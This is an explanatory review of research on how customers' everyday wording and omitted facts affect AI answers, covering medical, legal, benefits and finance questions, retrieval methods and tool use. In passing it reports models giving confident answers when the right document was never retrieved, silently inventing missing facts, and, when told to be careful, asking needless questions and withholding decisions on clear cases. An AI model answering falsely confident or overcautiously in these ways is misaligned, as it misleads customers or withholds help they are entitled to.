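Most studies start with professional text and rewrite it to sound like a patient. *Evaluating Health Question Answering Under Readability-Controlled Style Perturbations* (Rahman and Lybarger, 2025) instead started with Reddit questions that medical experts had answered. GPT-4o rewrote 350 of them in eight styles, including a layperson's and an expert's. Ten open models answered the original posts and the rewrites, and GPT-4o graded the answers against the experts' replies.

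Every style tended to lower the scores, and professional styles lowered them more. The best model in each of four families lost 2 to 4 points out of 100 for correctness on the layperson's version and 5 to 11 on the expert's. If models simply preferred medical terms, the expert versions should have raised the scores.

Lost details probably explain part of the drop. In one post, a woman's foot had been severed in a car accident and reattached, leaving her with a shorter leg, a tilted pelvis and worsening back pain. The elementary-school version cuts the post from 364 words to 96 and says that she "hurt her foot and leg". The models answered the short version, but GPT-4o compared their answers with a reply to the long one. Reviewers checked a separate sample of 120 rewrites and judged that 0.8% failed to keep the meaning and another 12.5% kept it partly. Their three-point scale may have been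 too coarse to catch losses like this.

The grading is also uncertain. GPT-4o's scores correlated at only 0.36 with those of medical students, who agreed only moderately with each other (0.47). The expert versions lowered one DeepSeek model's score for coherence and fluency by 12 points, slightly more than they lowered its score for correctness. Jargon in a question shouldn't make the answer much less fluent, so GPT-4o may have been reacting to the style of the answers.

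This test shows why a drop in accuracy after rewriting is weak evidence against everyday language. When the original is in a patient's words, the professional version is the one missing details. The test doesn't show that patients get better answers than doctors do.

### Leading questions in technical and plain language

Patients often ask questions that suggest an answer. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such wording changes models' conclusions. The study paired positive questions, such as "Does this treatment work?", with negative ones, such as "Does this treatment not work?" Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered both using the same summaries of clinical trials. Another model judged whether the two answers agreed about what the trials had found.

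When models answered the same positive question twice, their conclusions agreed 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% when one question was positive and the other negative. The drop was larger in four-turn conversations, where the user kept pressing the same view. Agreement there fell from 78.4% to 70.7%.

For two of the question types, the researchers also replaced the technical names of treatments and conditions with plain ones.

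| Wording | Same question twice | Positive and negative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 76.1% | 71.5% |
| Plain | 75.5% | 71.9% |

Plain language made no significant difference to consistency, and it did not make models more susceptible to leading questions. But these figures only compare questions worded in the same style. A model that always gave one conclusion to the technical question and the opposite conclusion to the plain one would look perfectly consistent in both styles. The test also doesn't measure whether the conclusions were right.

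Some of the plain versions also changed the question by dropping details. "Adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy" for "uterine carcinosarcoma" became "treatment after surgery" for "womb cancer". The models could recover the missing details because they received the correct trial summaries with each question. A system that had to search for its own evidence might return trials of a different treatment for a different cancer.

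### Tone, typos and conversation

In the 2025 study *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues changed parts of patients' messages that should not affect treatment. The changes included typing errors, colourful language and cues about the patient's gender. According to a summary by Yun and colleagues, these changes shifted treatment recommendations by 7 to 9% on average.

Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice* describes a test of four models on cases from oncology, dermatology and general medicine. In simulated conversations between patients and chatbots, accuracy fell by roughly 7%. In follow-up work, changes of style or tone did not affect human doctors' judgements, which makes it harder to argue that the models were responding to something medically important. But the changes involved more than vocabulary, so the 7% can't be used to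 estimate how much everyday words alone reduce accuracy.

Omar and colleagues studied communication style directly in a 2026 paper in the *American Journal of Medicine*. According to Xia, an AI agent gave different advice depending on how the patient communicated. Xia sees no conflict with the hospital results, because Omar and colleagues tested conversations, where the patient's manner can change what the agent asks next. Xia also notes that they tested relatively few styles and did not distinguish advice that reached a different conclusion from advice that differed only in wording.

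Conversation is a plausible source of extra errors. If a patient writes "I'm terrified it's my heart", the model may ask several questions about chest pain, and she may never mention that she started a new medicine last week. A calmer patient with the same symptoms might get a more general first question and mention the medicine. The two conversations would then contain different facts, even though both patients knew the same things.

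Xia also suggests that earlier reports of register effects may be specific to conversation. The exam cases in *Same Illness, Different Voice* are evidence against this. The models received the whole story in a single message and asked no questions, yet accuracy still fell by 9.6 points, so badly chosen follow-up questions can't explain the loss.

To measure the effect of conversation, researchers could give a simulated patient a fixed set of facts and have it reveal each one only when the model asks. They would run the same patient once in calm, clinical language and once in anxious, everyday language, then compare the model's questions and diagnoses. The problem would lie in the questioning if the diagnoses differed only when the model had collected different facts, and in how the model interpreted the patient's words if they differed even when the facts were the same.

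## What happens when the system must first find a document or carry out a request?

Many customer assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they search for documents before answering. They do this because the model's training data may not include the company's fees, or may include only last year's. The customer's wording then affects both what the search finds and how the model interprets the question. A model that understands "food stamps" can still give a wrong answer if the search doesn't find the right page.

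A basic RAG system works like this:

1. The company splits its documents into short passages and builds an index of them.
2. When a question arrives, a search program called a retriever scores the passages and sorts them.
3. The system adds the top few passages, often five, to the model's prompt.
4. The model answers the question from those passages.

Researchers often judge the search by Recall@5, the share of questions for which a correct passage is among the first five results. Recall@5 doesn't measure the accuracy of the final answer, since a model may answer correctly without the passage or misread it.

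### How word matching fails

Lexical retrieval finds documents by the words they share with the question, and BM25 is the standard method. It adds up a score for every word *t* in the question:

score = Σ IDF(*t*) × *f* × (*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k* × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L* / *A*))

*f* is the number of times the word appears in the passage, *L* is the passage's length and *A* is the average passage length. *k* limits how much a repeated word can add to the score, and *b* controls the penalty for long passages. In *Where Does Retrieval Fail?*, a study of farming advice in Bangladesh, Reza, Maria and Nimi (2026) use the common values of 1.5 for *k* and 0.75 for *b*.

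IDF gives rare words more weight. In one common version, it equals ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5)), where *N* is the number of passages and *n* is the number that contain the word.

Suppose an agency has 51 passages. One of them, of average length, explains who can get food aid but says only "Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program", using each word once. With *f* = 1 and an average length, the fraction after IDF comes to 2.5 / 2.5 = 1, so each matching word adds exactly its IDF. (The passage counts below are invented.)

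| Word in the question | Passages that contain it | Points for the right passage |
|---|---|---|
| supplemental | 6 | 2.08 |
| nutrition | 4 | 2.45 |
| assistance | 12 | 1.43 |
| program | 20 | 0.93 |
| food | 5, but not this one | 0 |
| stamps | None | 0 |

The passage scores about 6.9 points when the search uses the official name and zero when it uses "food stamps". Changing *k* or *b* can't raise the second score because *f* is zero for both words. A passage of the same length about school meals that mentions "food" once scores 2.2 points and ranks higher. The model therefore receives a plausible passage about the wrong programme, which is arguably worse than receiving nothing.

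### Public benefits in two registers

Sapru (2026), in *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap*, tested search on 51 passages, each stating one US federal rule about eligibility for benefits such as food aid, Medicaid or help with heating bills. Sapru wrote each of 25 questions twice, once in the agency's language and once in plain words, such as "my heat is about to get shut off". Both versions of a question had the same correct passages, so their search results can be compared directly.

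| Search method | Correct passage ranked first: agency wording | Plain wording | Correct passage in top five: agency wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84% | 16% | 100% | 44% |
| TF-IDF | 88% | 24% | 100% | 44% |
| Term graph | 72% | 12% | 96% | 36% |

TF-IDF also scores shared words. The term graph links words only if they appear in the same passages of the agency's own text, so it cannot connect "food stamps" with a programme that the agency never calls by that name.

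For 14 of the 25 questions, BM25 found the correct passage with the agency's wording but not with plain wording, and the reverse never happened. If wording made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about once in 8,000 tries. The 14 were ordinary questions, such as whether a college student qualifies for food aid and how quickly emergency help arrives. Plain wording did worse because it had less vocabulary in common with the correct passage. On average, the plain versions shared only 11% of their content terms with that passage, while the agency versions shared 63%.

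How often this would happen to real applicants is much less certain. Sapru wrote all the questions, and someone illustrating a vocabulary gap will tend to choose plain words that don't match the official ones. A real applicant might use the word "SNAP" after seeing it in a letter. On the other hand, the collection is so small that five passages picked at random would include any given one about 10% of the time. A real agency has far more pages, so the right one could be harder to find.

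The 56-point drop is in retrieval recall, since no language model answered the questions. A model could still recognise "food stamps" and answer from memory, though its answer wouldn't draw on the company's up-to-date documents. Adding official terms from a small word list recovered much of the loss. Sapru didn't test dense retrieval, which might have avoided much of it.

### Does searching by meaning close the gap?

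In dense retrieval, a model turns each passage and each question into a long list of numbers, and the system picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. If the model has learned that "food stamps" and "Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program" mean much the same thing, the system can match them even though they share no words. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that dense retrieval consistently beat BM25 in a test on Korean statutes, and attributes this to the mismatch between users' words and the law's.

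A dense retriever that beats BM25 can still be sensitive to changes in wording. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) tested two dense retrievers, Contriever and ModernBERT Embed, on trivia and web-search questions. They used GPT-4o mini with three different prompts to rewrite 5,000 questions from each of four datasets in an informal style. The table shows how often the top five retrieved passages contained the answer.

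| Dataset | Contriever: original | Informal | ModernBERT: original | Informal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 69.7% | 55.8% | 74.1% | 64.0% |
| EntityQuestions | 68.5% | 61.1% | 68.0% | 62.5% |
| MS MARCO | 25.3% | 15.0% | 40.7% | 34.4% |
| Natural Questions | 64.7% | 54.8% | 68.7% | 62.2% |

On average, Contriever loses about 10 points and ModernBERT about 7. The 40% drop that the paper highlights is Contriever's relative loss on MS MARCO, where recall fell from 25% to 15%. Some of the loss on Natural Questions may come from flawed rewrites, since two annotators judged that only 90% of a small sample of its informal questions kept the original meaning.

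These rewrites mostly changed the tone of the questions. For example, "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" became "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!" The rewrite kept the title, which is the most useful search term. The dense retrievers therefore lost recall because of the chatty tone alone, and the test doesn't measure how they would handle an everyday term such as "food stamps" in place of the official name.

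Stuffy wording was about as harmful as informal wording. In a separate set of rewrites designed to be hard to read, a question about who stars in a new film began "In the upcoming cinematic production". ModernBERT lost an average of 8 points on these, slightly more than on the informal ones. These retrievers seem to work best on short, ordinary questions and do worse when the wording is more formal or less formal than that.

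Informal wording usually moved the right passage lower in the results but didn't remove it. It lowered ModernBERT's average score by 7 points in the top five results but only 2.4 points in the top 100. A company could recover some of these passages by retrieving more results and sorting them again with a slower, more accurate model.

The study of farming advice is closer to the benefits problem, and its results are more worrying. Farmers describe what they can see, such as yellowing leaves, while the official documents name the disease. Dense retrieval put the correct passage in the top ten for only 9.3% of the farmers' questions, compared with 97.0% of formally worded safety questions, such as those about pesticide doses. Across all questions, BM25 did slightly better than dense retrieval (50.6% against 46.4%).

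But these were different questions, so the 88-point difference doesn't measure the effect of register. Yellow leaves have many possible causes, and Reza and colleagues counted only one exact passage as correct. They excluded 100 of the original 400 farmers' questions because their annotators couldn't agree on the right passage. A farmer who names the disease has already diagnosed the problem, so the formal question contains more information as well as more formal words.

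*STARD* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2024) took 1,543 legal questions from real consultations on a Chinese government website and had law students find the relevant articles of law among 55,348. For example, someone bitten by a neighbour's dog asks about a "pet", while the law talks about damage caused by "domestic animals". The best search method found 90.7% of the relevant articles in its first 100 results (Recall@100). That is respectable for everyday questions, but an assistant that reads only the first five results would miss more. The dataset has no professional versions of the questions, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from wording.

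Dense retrieval probably closes much of the vocabulary gap in widely discussed subjects, where the official and everyday names often appear together in training data. It may help much less with a company's internal product names. A bank could check by running Sapru's paired test on its own documents with a dense retriever, which would take little work because nobody has to grade answers.

### When the model decides whether to search

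In adaptive RAG, the system searches only when a search seems necessary. This saves time on easy questions, but a customer's wording can affect whether the system searches.

*How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of deciding when to search. One triggers a search when the probabilities of the model's next words suggest uncertainty, and the other lets the model write its own searches as it reasons. Twelve people split the work of rewording 600 general-knowledge questions, producing two new versions of each. In the worst case, at least one of the two versions changed whether the system searched for 55% of questions. On one dataset, this rate stayed between about 43% and 45% whatever the model's randomness setting, including zero, so random sampling explains little of it.

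Informal wording sometimes reduced accuracy sharply. With a dense retriever and questions that require several facts, QwQ-32B correctly answered 59.2% of the original questions, 55.2% of the informal versions written by a model and 43.4% of those written by people. This suggests model-written versions can understate the problem. In another comparison, which seems to use BM25, the same model's accuracy fell only from 61.0% to 57.1% on the human-written versions, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the set-up.

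The human versions weren't always fair, either. One original question asks which of two films has the director who was born earlier, and the human version begins "Who was born first director of". The original asks for a film but the human version asks for a person, so a correct answer to the human version could be marked wrong. The rewriters were also researchers in or near language processing who had seen the answers, so they weren't typical of customers.

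That example shows how a small difference in wording can grow, because each search builds on the last. The first two searches were nearly the same for both versions, but by the fourth, the model was looking for the director of a Korean film, although the film in question, *Harvest: 3,000 Years*, is Ethiopian.

### Did the search fail, or the answer?

A company that sees a wrong answer needs to know whether the model had the right document. If it didn't, a better model may not help much.

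Cao and colleagues compared models with and without retrieval on PopQA. Across informal, overly complex, polite and error-filled rewrites of the questions, the score fell by an average of 22.5% with retrieval and 10.8% without it, relative to the original score. Informal wording alone made almost no difference when the models answered from memory, so nearly all of the loss it caused with retrieval came from the search.

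Some of the apparent loss on other datasets came from the scoring method. For Qwen2.5-72B on MS MARCO, informal wording lowered the score by 20.7% when a program looked for the reference answer's exact words, but by only 4.1% when another model judged the answers.

Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) separate the two kinds of failure more directly in *Lost in the Request*. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra a set of 400 questions about emails in the archive of Enron, a bankrupt energy company, and checked whether the right email was among the five the system found. They then reworded the questions in several ways, including "long-winded" versions that buried the question in chatter and "indirect" ones that hinted at it. SPLADE is a retriever that has learned which words matter and can add related ones.

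| Wording and retriever | Change in Recall@5 | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Long-winded, BM25 | −28.0 points | −26.0 points |
| Long-winded, SPLADE | −0.2 points | −3.0 points |
| Indirect, SPLADE | −1.8 points | −3.2 points |

With BM25, almost all the loss in accuracy came from the search. The extra words in the chatter matched other emails and pushed the right one out of the top five. Among questions that BM25 had handled well before the rewording, recall was 95.7% for the least padded quarter and 44.6% for the most padded. A bank customer who describes her morning before mentioning a stolen card could have the same problem. With SPLADE, the search results were barely worse, and the remaining loss came mostly from how the model interpreted the question.

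Failed searches are hard for customers to spot. Chen and colleagues examined 237 cases in which the right email never reached the model. The model gave a confident answer anyway in 74% of them and reported that the information was missing in only 23%.

*A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) introduces two sets of US legal questions, one from bar exams and one about state housing law. On a scale of word similarity from 0 to 1, questions and their supporting passages scored 0.07 and 0.09, compared with about 0.27 in common search benchmarks. This measure differs from Sapru's share of content terms, so the numbers aren't comparable. BM25 put a correct passage in the top ten for 5% of the bar questions and 41% of the housing questions. The dense retriever E5-large did so for 7% and 51%.

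Professionals wrote the bar questions, so everyday vocabulary can't be the explanation here. A bar question tells a story about particular people, while the supporting passage states a general rule, and someone has to work out which rule applies to the story. Paraphrasing the questions in simpler language didn't improve the search and sometimes made it slightly worse. A customer's question often both tells a story and uses the wrong words for the search.

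Giving Llama 3 8B the correct passage raised its accuracy by at most 20 points. Zheng and colleagues point out that finding the right passage for 10% more questions would therefore add only about 2 points. GPT-4o mini also struggled with the bar questions when it had the right passage, but retrieved statutes raised its accuracy on housing questions by 23.5 points. These are old, small models, and current ones should make better use of a passage. In any system, though, the benefit of better search is limited by how well the model can use what the search finds.

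### When the customer wants something done

Some assistants also act for customers, for example by cancelling a payment or moving an appointment. Chen and colleagues tested this with the 50 conversations in the hard part of ToolTalk and 90 email tasks from WorkBench, two benchmarks in which a model must choose and use software tools. The table gives the change in GPT-5.6 Terra's score, in percentage points, when only the wording of the request changed.

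| Wording | Email questions | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9 | −12.2 |
| Indirect | −3.2 | −22.4 | −10.7 |

Casual wording, with lower-case letters and abbreviations such as "pls", had no significant effect on scores on any of the three benchmarks. Formal wording significantly lowered scores on both tool benchmarks, and indirect wording did so on all three.

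Formal requests mostly led the model to do too little. On WorkBench, the share of tasks in which it used no tool at all rose from 0.4% to 12.2%, an increase nearly equal to the loss in accuracy. Unwanted changes to the user's data fell from 8.9% to 4.8%, as one would expect if the model acted less often.

Sentence structure may be the reason. "Cancel my Friday payment" puts the action in the main verb, while the formal rewrites often put it in a subordinate clause, as in "I would be grateful if you could cancel my Friday payment". An indirect version might be "I don't think I can afford Friday's payment", which contains no request. A sensible human assistant might check before cancelling, but WorkBench would count that as a failure because it scores only whether the task was done. Some of the loss from indirect requests may therefore come from reasonable caution.

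Several details make these results less certain. On ToolTalk, even a concise rewrite that was meant to be neutral lowered the score by 9.0 points, so part of the 13.9-point drop could come from rewording of any kind. This is less of a concern for the WorkBench result for formal wording, because no neutral rewrite there lowered the score by more than 2.6 points. But the researchers didn't correct for having run 42 comparisons, and under a strict correction only the ToolTalk result would remain significant. For indirect requests on WorkBench, only 64 of the 90 rewrites passed the checks on meaning and style, yet the reported result seems to include all 90.

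The results also vary between models. On ToolTalk, formal wording lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score by 16.7 points but Kimi K2.6's by only 3.5, which was not significant. Indirect wording significantly lowered all three models' scores on that benchmark.

The results also don't prove that casual wording is harmless. The 95% interval for ToolTalk runs from a 12.7-point loss to a 4-point gain, which is far too wide to pass a reasonable equivalence test. When the researchers replaced SPLADE with a dense retriever, BGE-M3, casual wording lowered scores on the email questions by a significant 3.2 points.

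The apparent conflict with the benefits study comes largely from two meanings of "formal". Sapru's formal questions contained the agency's own terms, which helped the search because the documents contained them too. Chen and colleagues' formal requests were courteous and used complete sentences, but they added no professional vocabulary. Elaborate courtesy can stop a system from acting, so "Block my card pls" might work better than "I was wondering whether it might be possible to have my card blocked". A company that tests its assistant only on tidy, polite requests could therefore miss both failures to find documents and failures to act.

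## What happens when customers leave out facts as well as terms?

A fair test of everyday wording keeps every fact that the answer depends on. Customers often leave some out, because people who don't know the professional term usually don't know the rule behind it either. Someone who has never heard of Regulation E has no reason to mention the day she reported the problem to the bank. Customers' questions differ from exam questions in four ways, and a model that handles the other three well can still give many customers a wrong answer because of missing facts.

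### What laypeople leave out

*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a small writing study. Eight law students and eight undergraduates without legal training each worked from 50 real Chinese civil cases. For each case, they read the plaintiff's claims and the facts for two minutes, put the material away, and wrote to a legal assistant from memory, asking as the plaintiff whether the claims would succeed. Each case depended on two disputed points, and legal experts had marked the key detail for each point.

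The laypeople included 68.1% of the key details and the law students 86.6%, in texts of similar length. The laypeople left out at least one key detail in 176 of their 400 texts (44%), and the law students did so in 83 of their 400 (21%).

Each group had only eight people, so one or two careless writers could have shifted these figures noticeably. The study also tested memory, and legal training probably helps people remember legal details as well as recognise their importance. Real plaintiffs know their own cases much better than the participants did, but they don't read a court's tidy summary of the facts before they write.

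Zhang and colleagues then gave the incomplete texts to three models and had another model sort the replies.

| Reply | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated that information was missing | 7.3% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| Gave advice for different possibilities | 31.7% | 34.7% | 27.4% |
| Gave general advice that ignored the gap | 19.7% | 25.1% | 32.0% |
| Predicted the verdict | 41.3% | 34.4% | 36.3% |

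The second kind of reply can be perfectly good, since it tells the customer how the answer depends on the missing fact. The remaining replies, about 60 to 68%, ignored the missing fact. In one case, a farmer said a woman's sheep ate his crops, he took one of her sheep in retaliation, and the police had them both sign a document. She later took 500 bundles of his cornstalks. Kimi K2.5 told him he could "absolutely" sue for their value, although he hadn't said what was in the document, which might have given her the cornstalks.

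### Noticing the gap

*InsufficiencyBench* tests whether models notice missing facts in questions about US law. It has 58 complete questions and 144 versions that lack a legally important fact, all annotated by practising attorneys. A model should identify what is missing from the incomplete versions and avoid a firm conclusion, but answer the complete ones directly.

None of the ten leading models tested both hedged when a fact was missing and answered directly when nothing was. Some hedged either way, and others made up the missing fact and answered without saying so. A model that often tells customers "it depends" may therefore not have noticed that a fact is missing.

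The median share of missing facts that the models identified was 44%. The main score, called F2, combines this share (recall, *R*) with the share of the model's suggestions that were really missing facts (precision, *P*):

F2 = 5 × *P* × *R* / (4 × *P* + *R*)

The formula penalises overlooking a fact more than asking for an unnecessary one. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continually trained models, uses the same score in its own legal test. One question is about a goat that injured two farmhands, and leaves out which state's law applies and who owns the goat. A model that asks only about the state would score 0.56. One that asks about the state, the owner and two irrelevant matters would score 0.83. No model scored above 0.46 on *InsufficiencyBench*, even though the formula penalises extra questions so lightly.

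Giving a model the right documents doesn't reliably stop it from deciding a case when facts are missing. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, wrote unemployment-benefit cases using Colorado's official training materials. For example, whether a worker who quits over a pay cut can claim benefits depends partly on whether she objected to the cut. Four leading AI systems had the relevant law and guidance, but when a case lacked a necessary fact, they correctly withheld a decision only 15% of the time on average.

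### A correct number for a different question

In finance, when a customer leaves out a fact, the answer can look well supported but not apply to her. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, give the example of an Indian investment fund sold in two plans that hold the same investments. Only the Regular plan's fees include a distributor's commission. Over three years, the Direct plan returned 14.72% a year and the Regular plan 13.97%. A customer who asks what the fund returned without naming her plan could get either figure, and both are correct, but only one describes her investment. On 1 million rupees, the difference over the three years comes to about 29,300 rupees.

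When Yadav and colleagues gave 11 current models labelled figures for both plans, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol pointed out the missing detail in every answer that counted towards the results. Five other models accounted for 140 of the 149 answers in which a model chose one interpretation without saying so.

Some of these questions arguably did include the needed fact, but in everyday words. An investor who writes "I have been investing since 2021" probably means regular payments, which the industry calls a "systematic investment plan". All 81 answers that chose a payment pattern without saying so assumed a single lump sum.

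Poorly labelled company data makes the problem worse. In another experiment, a lookup tool returned a single, ambiguously named figure that was not the one the customer had asked for. When asked how much new money had flowed into a category of funds, GPT-4.1 reported the number in a field called "growth". That number was the change in the funds' total value, which was 2.9 times the true inflow. GPT-4.1 and two other models gave wrong answers 96 times out of 126 with ambiguous data, compared with 7 out of 126 when the tool returned every relevant figure with a clear label. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong 38 times out of 126 with the ambiguous data.

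Yadav and colleagues designed these cases to provoke mistakes, so the rates don't show how often real customers would get a wrong answer. The mistakes are hard to catch, though. These answers pass a check that each number appears in the company's records. When GPT-6.1 Sol judged answers using the data and an explanation of every field, it still passed 42 of the 52 that had chosen one reading of a vague question without saying so.

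### Which country's rules?

Customers rarely name their country. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts about topics such as tax and unemployment insurance, without naming a country. They tested each prompt in English and Chinese with three different instructions, which produced 2,520 answers. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each answer used.

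With no added instruction, about 24% of answers to English prompts used only US rules, and 51% of answers to Chinese prompts used only China's. Most of the other answers compared countries or stayed general. When Wang and Suresh told the models to give only one answer, the US-only share for English prompts rose to 74.5%, while the China-only share for Chinese prompts hardly changed, at 53.3%. Asking the models to be direct and concise had no such effect, so companies can probably ask for short answers safely, but insisting on a single answer is risky when the right one depends on something the customer hasn't mentioned.

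The prompts were bare phrases like "unemployment insurance and its coverage". A real message would often contain more clues, such as a currency. A company can also name its country in the prompt, but a general chatbot could easily describe China's unemployment benefits, accurately, to a Chinese speaker in Germany.

### Unsafe answers to patients' questions

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues collected 222 questions that people commonly type into a search engine, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" They put each question to four public chatbots in late 2024. Doctors then judged whether each answer met the standard of a qualified specialist, without knowing which chatbot had written it.

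| Chatbot | Problematic answers |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 (mostly version 3.1) | 43.2% |

Between 5% and 13.5% of answers, depending on the chatbot, were unsafe, meaning they could harm a patient who followed them. The most common fault was failing to ask about the patient's situation. When asked how to get mucus out of a child's throat, GPT-4o suggested water, soup and herbal tea without asking the child's age, although water can kill a young baby. All four chatbots gave a problematic answer about bleeding in pregnancy, where the likely causes depend on how far along the pregnancy is.

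These chatbots are now two years old, and only one doctor judged each answer, so the exact rates matter less than the kind of mistake. Draelos and colleagues also didn't test complete versions of the questions, so their study can't show how many of the errors came from missing facts.

### Where people and models lose information

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, compared complete information with what people tell a model. The researchers, from Oxford and elsewhere, gave 1,298 UK adults everyday medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

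The models did far better alone than with people:

| Stage | At least one relevant condition identified |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 91–99% |
| Model, at some point in a conversation with a participant | 66–73% |
| Participant's final answer after using a model | Under 34.5% |

The first loss, about 26 points on average, happened before the models made a correct suggestion. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Vocabulary can't explain much of this, because the researchers chose conditions whose symptoms people could describe without medical terms.

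The second and larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, because participants often left it out of their final answer. Choosing was hard because the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third were correct.

People who used a model were worse at naming a relevant condition than people who didn't, and no better at choosing the right kind of care. Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and newer models may ask better questions and give clearer answers. A better exam score alone wouldn't show that, because in several cases a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

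Simulated customers are a poor substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and it struggled with different scenarios than real people did. This is a reason for caution about legal tests such as *DLawBench*, in which 26 models interviewed simulated clients. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored only 0.562 out of 1 for the legal reasoning that followed. Models did worse with deferential or reticent clients, who need the most help, and may do worse still with real clients.

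### Do legal benchmarks show only the best case?

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues that legal benchmarks measure an upper bound on how well a model will serve people without a lawyer. For benchmark questions, an expert has picked out the relevant facts, put them in order and removed the rest. People representing themselves have to do this work. In a survey of US federal courts, judges and clerks reported that such people often omit important information or bury it in a long story.

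The paper also warns that the gap could widen as models improve, because better legal reasoning mostly helps people who can supply the right facts. *LexPilot* gives this some support. Zhang and colleagues had ten models predict the verdicts in 432 cases from complete and incomplete consultations, and scored them on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.646 with complete facts to 0.431 with incomplete ones, while the weakest model, LawLLM-7B, fell only from 0.218 to 0.161. Stronger models could lose more because they started from higher scores, but Claude Opus 5 was still by far the better choice for a client who had left something out. Some of the loss is unavoidable, since no lawyer could reliably predict a verdict without the decisive fact.

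"Upper bound" is a little too strong if it means a customer's version can never do better, because in the tests on legal scenarios a distressed tone sometimes made the important fact clearer. The argument is still convincing as a warning about typical use, and it applies to medicine too. The patients' records in the Shanghai study were complete, so its reassuring results are weak evidence about patients who forget to mention a symptom.

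Tests that preserve the facts are still useful, because when a model gets an incomplete question in everyday words wrong, either the wording or the missing facts could be the cause. The two problems also need different remedies, since translating "card" into "access device" won't reveal when the customer called the bank.

A better test would vary both things:

| | Reporting date included | Reporting date missing |
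|---|---|---|
| **Professional wording** | Correct answer: $50 at most | Correct answer: it depends on the date |
| **Everyday wording** | Correct answer: $50 at most | Correct answer: it depends on the date |

Comparing the two rows shows the effect of wording, and comparing the columns shows that of the missing fact. The test would also show whether models are less likely to notice that a fact is missing when the question is in everyday words, which none of these studies measured.

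### Asking a question or stating an assumption

A model that notices a missing fact can ask about it, or it can answer and explain what it has assumed. In *LexPilot*, Claude Opus 5's score for predicting verdicts rose from 0.431 to 0.557 after questions that drew out the missing facts, but fell to 0.386 after questions that didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed the same pattern. An irrelevant question therefore wastes the customer's time and can lead to a worse answer than asking nothing.

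Claude Opus 5 failed to ask a useful question in about a quarter of the incomplete cases, even when the instructions required a question and gave it two chances to ask. The simulated clients cooperated fully, but a real customer may give up after the second question.

Telling a model to be careful can make it ask too many questions. Yadav and colleagues had one small model check whether its data matched the question before answering. Wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but questions back to the customer rose from 1 to 33, and plainly correct answers fell from 11 to none. Even with clearly labelled data, the model asked a needless question 21 times out of 53. Afane and colleagues found that telling models to withhold decisions when facts were missing made them hold back on clear cases too.

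A checklist worked better. Afane and colleagues had the system list the rules' requirements, compare each with the claimant's facts, and decide only if nothing was missing. Accuracy across clear and incomplete cases reached 89%. The checklist should suit banks and insurers, whose rules often specify exactly which facts matter, better than it suits a doctor whose patient has a vague complaint.

An assistant doesn't need to ask about every missing fact. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026), a medical test, treats a case as decidable if the missing information couldn't change the conclusion. By that standard, a bank's assistant needs the date to say how much a customer could owe on her stolen card, but not to tell her to report it immediately.

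A model can still give a useful answer before the customer supplies the missing fact. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) recommends answering the part that the law and the known facts support, stating what the answer depends on, and asking for the missing fact. For the stolen card, the model could say: "If you told us within two business days of learning that the card was gone, the most you could owe is $50. After that it could be $500 or more. When did you notice, and when did you tell us?"

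This seems the best default when there are only two or three possibilities and the customer can easily tell which one applies to her. Yadav and colleagues would first have the assistant look up anything the company already has on record, which for a bank probably includes the date of her call. A long list of possibilities is less helpful, as participants in the Oxford study found when they had to choose between diagnoses. When a wrong assumption could be dangerous, the chatbot should ask first, for example by finding out how old a child is before it suggests anything to drink.

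## Does translating the customer's words into professional terms help?

Translation can help when the customer's words don't appear in the documents, or when the facts that matter are hard to find in a long story. It can make the answer worse when the customer's own words would have worked.

A company can translate the customer's words before the system searches or before the model answers. It can also train its models on everyday wording, which makes translation less necessary.

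| Where the remedy acts | What it changes | Extra cost per question | Error it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | The search terms | Almost nothing for a word list, one or more model calls for a rewrite | The system finds documents about something else |
| Before the answer | The text the model answers from | Usually one more model call | The rewrite invents or loses facts |
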